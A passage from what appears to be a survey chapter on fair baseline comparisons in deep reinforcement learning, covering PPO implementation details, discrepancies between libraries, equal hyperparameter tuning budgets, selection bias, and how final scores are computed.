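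$$L^V = \max\left[(V_\theta - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ \left(\mathrm{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right],$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the update. Once a prediction has moved more than $\epsilon$ towards its target, the clipped error is the larger of the two, and the network stops learning from that example. Since $\epsilon$ is in units of return, the effect depends on how the program scales rewards. The evidence for this detail is poor: one study found no benefit and another found that it hurts.

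Some implementation choices are very hard to notice. Adam, the usual optimiser, adds a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. OpenAI's program sets this constant to $10^{-5}$, while the default is $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch and $10^{-7}$ in TensorFlow, the two main neural network libraries. The paper doesn't mention the value, and the program offers no option to change it.

Even "the official implementation" is ambiguous, because OpenAI revised it several times. The ICLR Blog Track post lists average Breakout scores of 275 from the original paper, 114 from a 2018 version and 409 from the final 2020 version. The corresponding Hopper scores are about 2250, 2316 and 2449, so testing only on robot tasks would have missed most of the change.

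### How much of PPO's advantage came from its code

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked whether PPO had beaten its predecessor TRPO because of its clipped policy objective or because of implementation details. They identified nine "code-level optimisations" in the official PPO program that the TRPO program lacked. These included value clipping, learning-rate decay, reward scaling, standardised observations and a special initialisation of the weights.

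Most of these extras work with either update rule, so Engstrom and colleagues could test all four combinations. Each entry in the table is the average return of at least 80 agents, with a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than 140 points to either side.

| Update rule | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
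| TRPO | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

Researchers had usually compared PPO with the extras to TRPO without them. In that comparison, PPO scores higher by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the extras, PPO scores 56 points lower than TRPO on Walker2d, and its lead shrinks to 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's advantage on these tasks therefore came from the extras.

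Engstrom and colleagues go further and conclude that the update rule has no significant effect once the extras are held fixed. Their table doesn't quite support this, because on Humanoid with the extras, TRPO beats PPO by 224 points and the confidence intervals are far apart. The two rows with extras also differ in tuning. The search for TRPO's settings covered the configuration of the extras, while PPO kept the official configuration.

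They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best configuration of the extras. This version scored 2867, 2371 and 831 on the three tasks and fell clearly short of full PPO only on Walker2d. Removing clipping may have made little difference on the other two tasks partly because clipping constrains the policy less than its formula suggests. At the start of each round of updates, the new and old policies are identical and every probability ratio is 1, so the first step is the same with or without clipping. The largest ratios also regularly exceeded the nominal limit.

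A separate experiment tested all 16 on/off combinations of four of the extras, using five seeds and a range of learning rates. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay each mattered for reaching the highest returns on Humanoid and Walker2d. The experiment left out the other five extras because including them would have taken too much computation, so their individual effects remain unknown.

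Later libraries copied the extras, and researchers now usually use "PPO" to mean the update rule and the extras together. A new update rule compared with PPO needs the same extras. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the update rule with the effect of the extras, as the comparison between PPO and TRPO did.

### Five PPO programs on 56 games

Researchers often treat different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that did so. Some used a library's version in place of the original. Others switched versions within a study, for example by using one implementation of SAC for a single agent and another for several agents.

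In a pilot study, Hundal and colleagues trained five DQN programs on three Atari games, with the same hyperparameters and five runs each. Most scored lower or varied more than the version in Google's Dopamine library, which DQN's inventors had endorsed as accurate. Reading the code revealed two differences between Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. At the start of an episode, when there are fewer than four frames to stack, Stable-Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of a frame, while Dopamine uses zeros. Stable-Baselines3 also starts lowering the probability of a random action immediately, while Dopamine does so only after a waiting period. Hundal and colleagues think the exploration schedule could explain why the learning curves rise at different speeds, though they did not test this by equalising the schedules.

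The main experiment used PPO, partly because it needs much less memory than DQN. It included the official implementation from OpenAI's Baselines and the versions in Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou, all with nearly the same hyperparameters as in the PPO paper. Five runs per game on 56 games for each implementation made 1,400 runs in total, and the whole study used about 10,000 GPU hours. A run's score was its average return over the last 100 training episodes, and a run counted as superhuman if it beat a professional human tester.

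The PPO implementations in Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman in half of their runs, while those in RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in less than 15%. A paper that took its PPO baseline from RLlib or Tianshou could have reported a large improvement for almost any competent method.

The three better programs were indistinguishable across all games combined, but an analysis of variance (a test for differences between several averages) on each game found significant differences in nine. The last column shows Baselines with its time limit corrected.

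| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
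| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

### The causes in the code

Hundal and colleagues then read the source code of the three better programs, reconciled the differences they found and ran the programs again. Baselines used the older Gym library, which allowed episodes of more than 108,000 frames, while the other two used Gymnasium, which ends them at 108,000. Setting the same limit in Baselines removed the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. The one confirmed cause was therefore a setting of the environment rather than of PPO.

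The programs also use different library functions to limit the size of gradients, and Baselines averages gradients over several processes. Disabling either feature did not remove the discrepancies.

Results still differed in six games. After Hundal and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL pointed to two more inconsistencies, in value clipping and in the treatment of episodes that run out of time, that might explain the remaining differences. A program can treat a timeout as a true end, after which no reward follows, or add the estimated value of the state where play stopped. No rerun has confirmed either explanation.

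The evidence for the remaining six games is also uneven. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three would come out significant by chance. The usual strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Under that correction, only Chopper Command still shows a significant difference after the time limit is equalised. The gap in that game is sixfold, and its cause is unknown.

Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example in their repository. The library can do much better, since its documentation lists a score of about 400 points on Breakout, matching Stable-Baselines3. The experiment therefore measured what a careful user gets by following the published example. That is still the right thing to measure for a baseline, because most researchers who borrow one also follow the published example. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the study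 appeared.

### Whether the conclusions change

To test whether such differences affect research findings, Hundal and colleagues repeated a 2017 study that had recommended hyperparameters for DDPG on HalfCheetah. They followed its settings but used DDPG from Stable-Baselines3, with five runs per value. Two of the three conclusions changed. The original study found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units was best, but in the rerun it only matched one with two layers of 100. The original also found that leaving rewards unscaled beat both alternatives, but the rerun showed no clear difference. Both studies found that a batch size of 128 worked best.

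In both failures an advantage disappeared but did not become a disadvantage, and five runs on one task can easily miss a real difference. The replication is therefore good evidence that the old recommendations don't automatically transfer to the new program, but weaker evidence that they are wrong for it.

In *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Janssens (2025) ran PPO, SAC and TD3 from Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight robot tasks, with five seeds per setting. When all three libraries used the same hyperparameters, the ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same, although the gaps changed. When each library used its own defaults, the ranking arguably changed in half of the comparisons. Statistically, 39% of the results agreed with the original papers, 32% were worse and 30% were better, but the robot environments had also changed version since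 those papers.

The thesis also shows how hard it is to give two programs the same hyperparameters. PPO's minibatch setting is the size of a minibatch in Stable-Baselines3 and the number of minibatches in CleanRL. TorchRL reverses the setting for how quickly the target network follows the main one, so 0.005 elsewhere corresponds to 0.995 in TorchRL. When several copies of the environment run in parallel, CleanRL's TD3 counts one step each time all the copies advance, while Stable-Baselines3 counts one step per copy, so CleanRL collects several times as much data for the same nominal training length.

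### Differential testing

Software engineers check two programs that should do the same thing by giving them the same input and comparing the outputs. They call this differential testing. In reinforcement learning two correct programs rarely produce identical scores, so Hundal and colleagues compare distributions of scores over many runs. Their procedure, extended with the cheaper component tests they also discuss, goes as follows:

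1. Choose a reference program, preferably the original at a stated version or one that the method's inventors endorse.
2. Give both programs the same environments, wrappers and training length. Match hyperparameters by what they do in the code, since names can mislead.
3. Feed single components the same data and weights, and compare the results. The advantages, losses and processed observations should agree up to rounding error.
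4. Train complete agents with both programs, using several seeds on many environments.
5. Compare the scores over the whole suite and for each environment. Hundal and colleagues call one program better if the estimated chance that its run beats the other's is above 50%, the confidence interval excludes 50%, and the interval's upper end exceeds 75%.
6. Where scores differ, read both programs for a possible cause, equalise that one thing and train again. If nothing explains the gap, ask the developers.
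7. Publish the differences that remain.

Component tests take almost no compute and show where a fault lies. They cannot cover everything, because libraries divide the algorithm differently, and one may merge two functions that another keeps separate. Full training runs catch faults anywhere in the program, but they take a lot of compute, and the researcher must then find the cause.

A wide suite matters more here than in an ordinary comparison of methods. Hundal and colleagues note that the small game subsets proposed with Atari-5 would have missed the discrepancies in six of the nine games. Passing the test does not prove equivalence, because a test with few runs can miss a large difference. It is also weak evidence of correctness if both programs descend from the same source. The PPO implementations in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL are both modelled on OpenAI's final version, so they may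 share its mistakes.

### Single files and shared modules

A researcher can avoid much of this checking by building the new method and the baseline from the same code. *CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021) supports this by putting each algorithm in a single file with all its details. Its PPO for Atari takes 337 lines, whereas in a modular library the reader has to follow the algorithm through 7 to 15 files on average. To test an idea, the researcher copies the baseline's file, edits the relevant lines and publishes both files. An automatic comparison then shows every change, including accidental ones. For instance, CleanRL's basic PPO and its Atari version differ by about 30 lines.

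The drawback is duplicated code. If someone corrects a mistake in one file, it remains in the others until someone corrects it there too, so a baseline can still contain a mistake that has been corrected in the new method.

In a modular library, both methods call the same replay memory, environment wrappers and evaluation code, so a correction reaches them together. *Stable-Baselines3* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes a library that shares widely used components but is designed to limit how much code a user has to understand before changing an algorithm. Automated tests cover 95% of its code, and the developers compared learning curves with those of earlier programs. Such tests can confirm that the code does what its programmers intended, but they can't show whether an intended default differs from the one in another library. Researchers can easily overlook inherited defaults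 that are set several files away.

A single file makes it easier for readers to verify that a comparison changes only one idea. Shared modules are safer for a study of many methods on many tasks, provided the researcher prints and compares the complete settings of every run. Neither design helps if the baseline and the new method come from different libraries.

### What shared run logs add

Readers may want to know what a program did in the runs behind a table, as well as what its code should do. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of nearly 25,000 recorded runs from a dozen or so libraries and reference programs, totalling 72,000 hours of training. Each record includes the full hyperparameters, the versions of all supporting software, the exact command with its seed, and measurements taken throughout training, such as losses, learning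 rate and elapsed time.

One of their case studies shows how this helps to isolate a change. PPO normally trains its value network on a mixture of observed rewards and the network's own later predictions, and they tested what happens if it uses observed rewards alone. They took existing PPO runs from Stable-Baselines3 as the baseline, retrieved the code and commands that had produced them, changed only the value target and trained three new runs on each of 15 environments. The modified PPO did worse on Atari and about equally well on the other tasks. They did not need to train the baseline again, and anyone can check that it used the same code apart from the value target.

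Published learning curves are a poor substitute for rerunning a baseline. The shaded band around a curve may mean one standard deviation, half of one, the full range of the runs or a confidence interval, and some well-known papers don't specify which. Smoothing hides variation, and a curve plotted against environment steps doesn't show computing time. When Cleanba's developers wanted to compare the speed of their training platform with older programs, they found only smoothed curves for a different set of games and had to rerun the baselines.

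*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from fixed datasets, treats open logs of final runs as a reproducibility standard for its own code releases. Huang and colleagues warn, however, that libraries in the collection evaluate agents differently and use different names for similar measurements, and that the collection does not track versions of runs. The logged runs may also come from a badly configured baseline.

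### When published scores can stand in for new runs

Copying a baseline's scores from an earlier paper saves computing time, but the scores may come from different experiments. In the ICLR Blog Track post's table of published PPO results, HalfCheetah scores range from about 1,700 for CleanRL to 9,664 for RLlib. CleanRL's agents had trained for two million steps and RLlib's for 44 million, and the RLlib score comes from a single seed. Much of the gap may come from training length, but the two scores side by side in a results table would suggest a huge difference between the programs.

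Reusing earlier baseline results is defensible when the new method runs in the same code version as the baseline, on the same version of the environment, with the same training length and evaluation procedure. The baseline must also have had comparable tuning. The original researchers should have published the score of every run, because readers can't properly estimate uncertainty from an average alone. Shared logs can satisfy most of these conditions, but a results table in an old paper almost never does.

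If the code differs slightly, a researcher can rerun the baseline on a few varied environments. If the new scores match the old ones, it is more reasonable to reuse the remaining old scores, although the nine games above show that two programs can score alike on most tasks and differently on a few. If even a partial rerun is impractical, the researcher can include the old scores as context, marking them as copied in the table and listing the known differences. Scores presented this way can support a claim about a very large gap, but not about a gap of a few per cent.

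Rerunning a baseline can produce a weak one. A researcher who had followed Tianshou's example would have ended up with a fully documented but very weak PPO. Raffin and colleagues point out that weak baselines inflate the apparent improvement of new methods. Published scores are therefore useful even to someone who reruns everything. If the new baseline scores well below them under the same conditions, the researcher should find out why before comparing anything with it.

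## Equal tuning and equal training budgets

A correctly implemented baseline, run on the right version of the environment, can still lose because nobody tuned it. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network. Researchers usually keep most of the defaults and adjust a few values by hand. They tend to spend months tuning their own method and much less time tuning the baseline. The extra search can find better settings, but it can also find settings that only look better because their runs were lucky.

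### Picking the luckiest configuration

Suppose a new method has 20 configurations, all with the same true average return $\mu$, and that single runs vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A researcher trains each configuration three times and keeps the one with the best average. Each average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If $\bar G_h$ is the average for configuration $h$, then

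$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar G_h\right] \approx \mu + \frac{1.87\,\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx \mu + 1.08\,\sigma.$$

A baseline with the same true average, run once on its default settings, has an expected score of $\mu$. The new method therefore leads by about 1.1 standard deviations of a single run, even though the two are equally good. Running the baseline more times would make its score steadier but would not raise its expected value.

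The table gives the expected excess for other searches, in standard deviations of a single run.

| Configurations tried | 3 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Real returns are often far from normally distributed. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 250 times on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with one fixed configuration. About 70% of the runs clustered around a return of 20 and the other 30% around 250. If those were the only two outcomes, the true average would be 89. If 20 configurations all had this distribution and each were run three times, there would be a 99% chance that the best-scoring one had at least two runs at 250, and so an average of 173 or more.

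The remedy is to use the tuning runs only to choose a configuration, then train that configuration again with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. In the example with 20 equal configurations, the expected score then falls back to $\mu$ because the luck does not carry over.

In their general guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues call this two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start, but warn that a sweep with few runs may not select the best configuration. The reported score is then lower than the method can achieve, and a narrow confidence interval from 100 fresh runs doesn't include the uncertainty in choosing the configuration. They suggest resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing the best configuration each time to see how much the tuned result varies. This shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove the bias, because each repetition still records the highest of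 several noisy averages, so an unbiased score still needs fresh runs.

Using fresh seeds also doesn't remove the real advantage an algorithm gains from a longer hyperparameter search. For example, Patterson and colleagues compared a simple Q-learning agent with a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The DQN's default settings came from another environment, and it looked much worse. Its performance improved greatly after they retuned it for Lunar Lander, which running the untuned DQN on more seeds would not have revealed.

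Even when every method gets a thorough search, noise in choosing configurations can lead to the wrong ranking. In the cross-environment study, Patterson and colleagues ran four methods on six small tasks, with 250 runs per configuration, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers in which the methods were tuned separately for each task with fewer runs. With three runs per configuration, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54% on Cliff World. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% and 14%.

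### SimPLe and Rainbow

The best-known case of an undertuned baseline concerns learning Atari games from little data. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's next frames and rewards, then trains a PPO agent inside this simulation. They allowed it only 100,000 decisions in the real game, about two hours of play. They reported that it needed fewer samples than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of 26 games, and less than a tenth as many on Freeway, its best case.

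Rainbow had indeed been retuned, but for one million interactions and on a single game, Pong. The comparison then took place at a tenth of that length. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted it to the smaller budget with three main changes:

- the network trained after every decision instead of every fourth;
- the learning targets looked 20 steps ahead instead of 3;
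- training began after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.

This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. It also used less computation, replaying 3.2 million transitions while SimPLe simulated 15.2 million. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not searched exhaustively and expected further tuning to help.

The retuned Rainbow had beaten scores from SimPLe's first preprint. In a later version, Kaiser and colleagues reported improved results and acknowledged a tie, with SimPLe better in 13 games and the retuned Rainbow better in the other 13. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, found the same even split with another retuned Rainbow. SimPLe needed almost four times as many network updates for its agent alone, and its full training took more than three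 weeks.

Castro later wrote that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger. The final scores support a weaker conclusion, that neither method clearly learned more from the same data at this training length, though Rainbow used far less computation. Either way, the original evidence that learning a model of the game gave an advantage disappeared once the baseline had suitable settings.

### Settings that suit one game or one training length

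Rainbow's original settings suited training runs of 50 million decisions but failed at 100,000. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied how common such mismatches are. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents designed for short training: DER, the data-efficient Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues, and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. They trained the agents on the same 26 games for 100,000 decisions and for 100 times as long (40 million frames). With five seeds per setting, this came to about 108,000 runs.

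To summarise the results, they ranked the values of each hyperparameter by final performance and averaged the ranks of values whose results overlapped. They then measured how far each value moved in the ranking when the agent, game or training length changed. For a hyperparameter $H$ with $|H|$ values, and with $R_j(h)$ the rank of value $h$ in setup $j$, their score is

$$\mathrm{THC}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{\max_j R_j(h) - \min_j R_j(h)}{|H|-1}.$$

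A score of 0 means that the ranking never changed. A high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

The best hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with all scores below 0.5, but mostly did not carry over between training lengths. Two of the worst cases were the number of steps between updates and, more surprisingly, the small constant in Adam's denominator. The best values carried over least between games, where scores were highest. For batch size, the ranking of values on Kangaroo was roughly the reverse of the ranking on Gopher.

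The contrast between games and agents arises partly because there were 26 games but only two agents. The score uses the largest difference in rank over all the setups, so it tends to rise with their number. Rankings from five seeds are also noisy. But neither point explains a consistent reversal such as the one between Kangaroo and Gopher, or the large changes between training lengths, where there were also only two setups.

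These rankings of settings can also affect the ranking of methods. If two methods keep their settings from a long benchmark, a short one may favor whichever has the more aggressive values. Patterson and colleagues note that shortening Atari experiments greatly changes the ranking of algorithms, and that nobody knows whether the 100,000-decision benchmark measures anything beyond a preference for aggressive learning. Cutting off a long learning curve early doesn't solve the problem, because the settings were chosen for the full length. Castro recommends that researchers explain how the training length relates to their question. He cites BBF, a method for the short benchmark, whose developers also trained it for longer to check that it kept improving.

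### A clipping range that reversed a ranking

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one shared default can matter. It compares methods for safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent collects rewards while keeping a separate cost, such as one for entering hazards, below a limit. Three of the methods, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O, extend PPO with different ways of controlling the cost. A fourth, FOCOPS, limits its policy updates without PPO's clipping range.

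The main comparison used a clipping range of $\epsilon = 0.3$. This value and other defaults came from a library that had tuned them for robot locomotion without safety limits. Tomilin and colleagues also lowered the clipping range on Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal. The table gives average rewards over three seeds after 300 million steps.

| Method | $\epsilon = 0.3$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
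|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (no clipping) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS beats all three PPO-based methods with the default clipping range but loses to all three by more than 30 points when the range is 0.1. A paper could have reported either table as a comparison of ways to handle safety, even though the ranking depended on a setting unrelated to safety.

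The second table isn't fair either, since it tunes the PPO-based methods and leaves FOCOPS at its defaults. In a separate sweep with 500 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues raised FOCOPS to 71.2 by changing one of its own settings. That leaves a gap of about 10 points, based on three seeds per setting and no joint search for any method. The comparison also has to account for cost, since at $\epsilon = 0.1$ P3O's average cost was 25.9, above the limit of 25, while PPOLag's was 24.9. The reversal also depends on the task. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm reaches for a target, only P3O overtook the default FOCOPS, by 116.4 to 112.9.

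### Giving every method the same search

The simplest remedy is an equal tuning budget. Patterson and colleagues ask, as a minimum, for the same number of configurations for each method. If one method has a single hyperparameter and another has two, the researcher might try six values of the first method's hyperparameter, and three values of one and two of the other for the second method. With an automatic search program, both methods should get the same number of search iterations, the same seeds per trial and the same training length. A full procedure would run as follows:

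1. Write down the hyperparameters and ranges for every method before the search.
2. Fix the number of configurations, the runs for each and the training length, which should match the length of the reported runs.
3. Count informal trials of the new method as part of its budget.
4. Extend a range if the best value lies at its edge, and give the other methods the same number of additional trials.
5. Retrain the chosen configurations with fresh seeds, and publish the ranges and the number of trials with the scores.

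Giving every method the same number of tuning trials favours methods with fewer hyperparameters, because six trials cover one hyperparameter well but five hardly at all. Whether this is unfair depends on the claim, since a method that needs a long search is also harder to use. The search ranges can also favour a new method, because its inventor knows where its good values lie but may have to guess for the baseline. Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest testing on environments where the baseline's inventors reported good results, since those inventors had good reason to tune it well there. They also consider it safer to give the baseline a small advantage than to risk overstating the new method's gain.

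### One configuration for every environment

Tuning separately for each environment gives luck a new opportunity each time. The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark, which some papers call the Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, instead requires one configuration for the whole suite. Patterson and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Run every configuration on every environment a few times, for instance three.
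2. Convert each return to the share of all runs in that environment, across methods and configurations, that scored lower.
3. Average these scores over the environments and choose the configuration with the highest average.
4. Run that configuration many more times on every environment, for instance 100, and report the new runs.

Averaging over environments makes the choice of configuration less noisy. In the example with 20 equal configurations, three runs on each of six environments give 18 runs per configuration. If the noise is similar across environments, the selection bias in the average falls from 1.08 standard deviations to $1.87/\sqrt{18} = 0.44$, and the fresh runs remove the rest.

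In 10,000 simulated applications to the six small tasks, the benchmark gave the correct overall order of the four methods every time with three tuning runs. One application took about 1,762 hours of processor time. Separate tuning with ten runs took 2,208 hours and often gave the wrong order. Three tuning runs were not enough for the benchmark to reliably determine the order on individual tasks.

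It also exposed failures that separate tuning had hidden. DeepQ, a close relative of DQN, looked reliable when each task had its own settings, but with one shared configuration it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Choosing the configuration on only part of the suite worked much less well. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two randomly chosen tasks and tested on all six, the ranking of the methods varied widely, even with 100 runs per configuration. Keeping tuning and test environments separate is therefore difficult in practice, because results on a small tuning set may be a poor predictor of results on the rest.

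Patterson and colleagues then used the benchmark to examine a disagreement about exploration noise in DDPG. The original version uses noise that is correlated from one step to the next. Later papers switched to independent noise and claimed, without evidence, that it made no difference. To test this, Patterson and colleagues ran 36 configurations three times on each of the 28 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, then ran the configurations they selected 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference in average performance between the two types of noise.

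Using one shared configuration across environments is a demanding test, but it isn't always relevant. An engineer with one simulated robot can tune for that robot and may not care whether the same settings work on another. For that engineer, the relevant test is to tune separately for each environment and evaluate with fresh seeds.

### Methods with nothing left to tune

An algorithm is fully specified if its description gives a value for every hyperparameter or a rule for setting it. Anyone can then run the algorithm on a new environment without choosing any hyperparameter values. Patterson and colleagues argue that deployment requires this, because an operator using reinforcement learning to cool a data centre can't try dozens of configurations on the real system.

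To test such a method, the researcher fixes the values or the rule in advance, runs it with several seeds and reports every run. This avoids selection bias because the researcher selects nothing. The rule can include an automatic search, or tuning early in the agent's lifetime, but the data and computation used for this count toward the method's totals.

Default values fully specify a program, but they don't make a comparison of algorithms fair. They usually come from a few simulated tasks, as with the clipping range in CRAX. Comparing two programs with their defaults can help a user choose which one to download, but it can't establish which algorithm is better.

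### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

Separate tuning and a shared configuration can give the same method quite different scores, and Adkins and colleagues use the difference as a measure of sensitivity. They first rescale $\hat p_e(h)$, the method's average performance on environment $e$ with configuration $h$:

$$\Gamma_e(h) = \frac{\hat p_e(h) - L_e}{U_e - L_e},$$

where $L_e$ and $U_e$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the performance observed in that environment. For a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, the sensitivity is

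$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma_e(h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Gamma_e(h).$$

Suppose configuration A scores 1.0 on the first task and 0.4 on the second, while configuration B scores 0.6 and 0.9. Tuning each task separately selects A for the first and B for the second, for an average score of 0.95. The best shared configuration is B, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.20.

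Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise its observations, value targets or advantages. They tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, giving 625 combinations, on five robot tasks with 200 runs each. All three ways of normalising advantages increased both the separately tuned score and sensitivity. For two of them, both based on percentiles of the returns, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. Since the shared-configuration score equals the tuned score minus $\Phi$, these two variants beat plain PPO when each task had its own settings but lost to it when all tasks shared one configuration.

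The same sensitivity can come from one hyperparameter or many, so Adkins and colleagues also measure how few hyperparameters a user must tune separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, performance levelled off after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned.

Both measures depend on the environments, the grid of values and the normalisation, and adding easy tasks can make a method look less sensitive. Small experiments also exaggerate $\Phi$, because luck raises the scores from tuning on each environment separately more than those from tuning on all of them together. For example, if 20 configurations are equally good and each is run three times in each of five environments, the true sensitivity is zero, but the expected estimate is about 0.6 times the standard deviation of a single run's score. With 200 runs instead of three, this error is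 small. Adkins and colleagues also dropped failed runs from the averages unless a configuration diverged more than 10% of the time, which makes fragile settings look better than they are.

### What to hold equal

An equal training budget requires a unit, and each unit favours a different kind of method.

| Held equal | Tends to favour | Suits a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | methods that train many times on each observation, through replay or a learned model | learning when data are expensive, as on a physical robot |
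| Gradient updates | methods with large batches or networks, since an update counts once whatever it costs | a change to the update rule with the rest of the agent fixed |
| Wall-clock time | methods that run well in parallel, and programs with faster code | what a user with the same hardware will get |
| Arithmetic operations | small networks and methods with few updates, even if they leave the hardware idle | computing cost across different machines |

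SimPLe looks best when only environment steps are counted, because this leaves out its millions of simulated steps. If training updates or hours had been counted instead, it would have been far behind the retuned Rainbow.

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO and SAC using 500 million environment steps for each, with SAC set to reuse each transition 16 times on average. Across four tasks, neither the PPO-based nor the SAC-based methods were better overall. On one of the tasks, however, PPO finished in 13 minutes, while SAC took 41 on the same graphics processor. In 13 minutes, SAC would have completed only about 160 million steps. On a slow simulator or a real robot, collecting the data would take most of the time, so PPO's speed advantage would shrink.

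The unit also affects the tuning budget. Running 20 configurations once each on that task would take a little over four hours for PPO and almost 14 for SAC. If each method got four hours instead, there would be time for only five SAC configurations. Researchers can use either rule, but they should report both the number of configurations and the hours so that readers can see which method got the larger search.

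## From raw returns to one score

Each final run produces thousands of episode returns, but a results table usually has room for only one number per method. The researcher has to choose which returns count, put those from different environments on a common scale and combine them.

### Which returns count

The first Atari benchmark, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), separated learning from testing. An agent trained for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning switched off, and only those 500 counted. This measures the policy a user would get by freezing the agent and deploying it, but it doesn't measure how quickly the agent learned. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could explore throughout training, collect very little reward, and still score well by using what it had learned during the test.

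Returns collected during training reflect the reward lost to exploration, so they suit an agent that has to collect reward while it learns. A method that explores with large random actions may therefore look worse during training than in a test without them. But switching exploration off doesn't always improve results. On Atari, policies that sometimes act at random tend to beat policies that never do, and researchers often leave some randomness on in test episodes. A paper should state whether its test episodes included random actions.

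The researcher also has to choose when in training to measure the score. Mnih and colleagues (2015) tested DQN at regular intervals and reported the best policy found, and many later papers did the same. The highest of many noisy evaluations is biased upward for the same reason as the score of the luckiest configuration. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, discuss this bias in the results of CURL and SUNRISE, two methods for the short Atari benchmark. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes removes the bias, but the score still doesn't show whether performance collapsed later in training.

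Machado and colleagues show such a collapse on the game Centipede. A linear learning method reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN peaked much lower but was more stable. The linear method still comes out ahead when methods are compared by their best checkpoint or by the area under the learning curve, which is in effect the average return over all of training. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average return over the last $k$ training episodes at several points. Their benchmark reports it for the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so readers can see both learning speed and stability.

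Recent papers still differ in how they measure final performance. *SACHI* (2026), which introduces a method for teams of agents, averages the returns from the last 5% of training. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that learn from fixed datasets, tests the final checkpoint for 100 episodes. Either rule is defensible if every method in the table follows it.

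### The discount factor in the score

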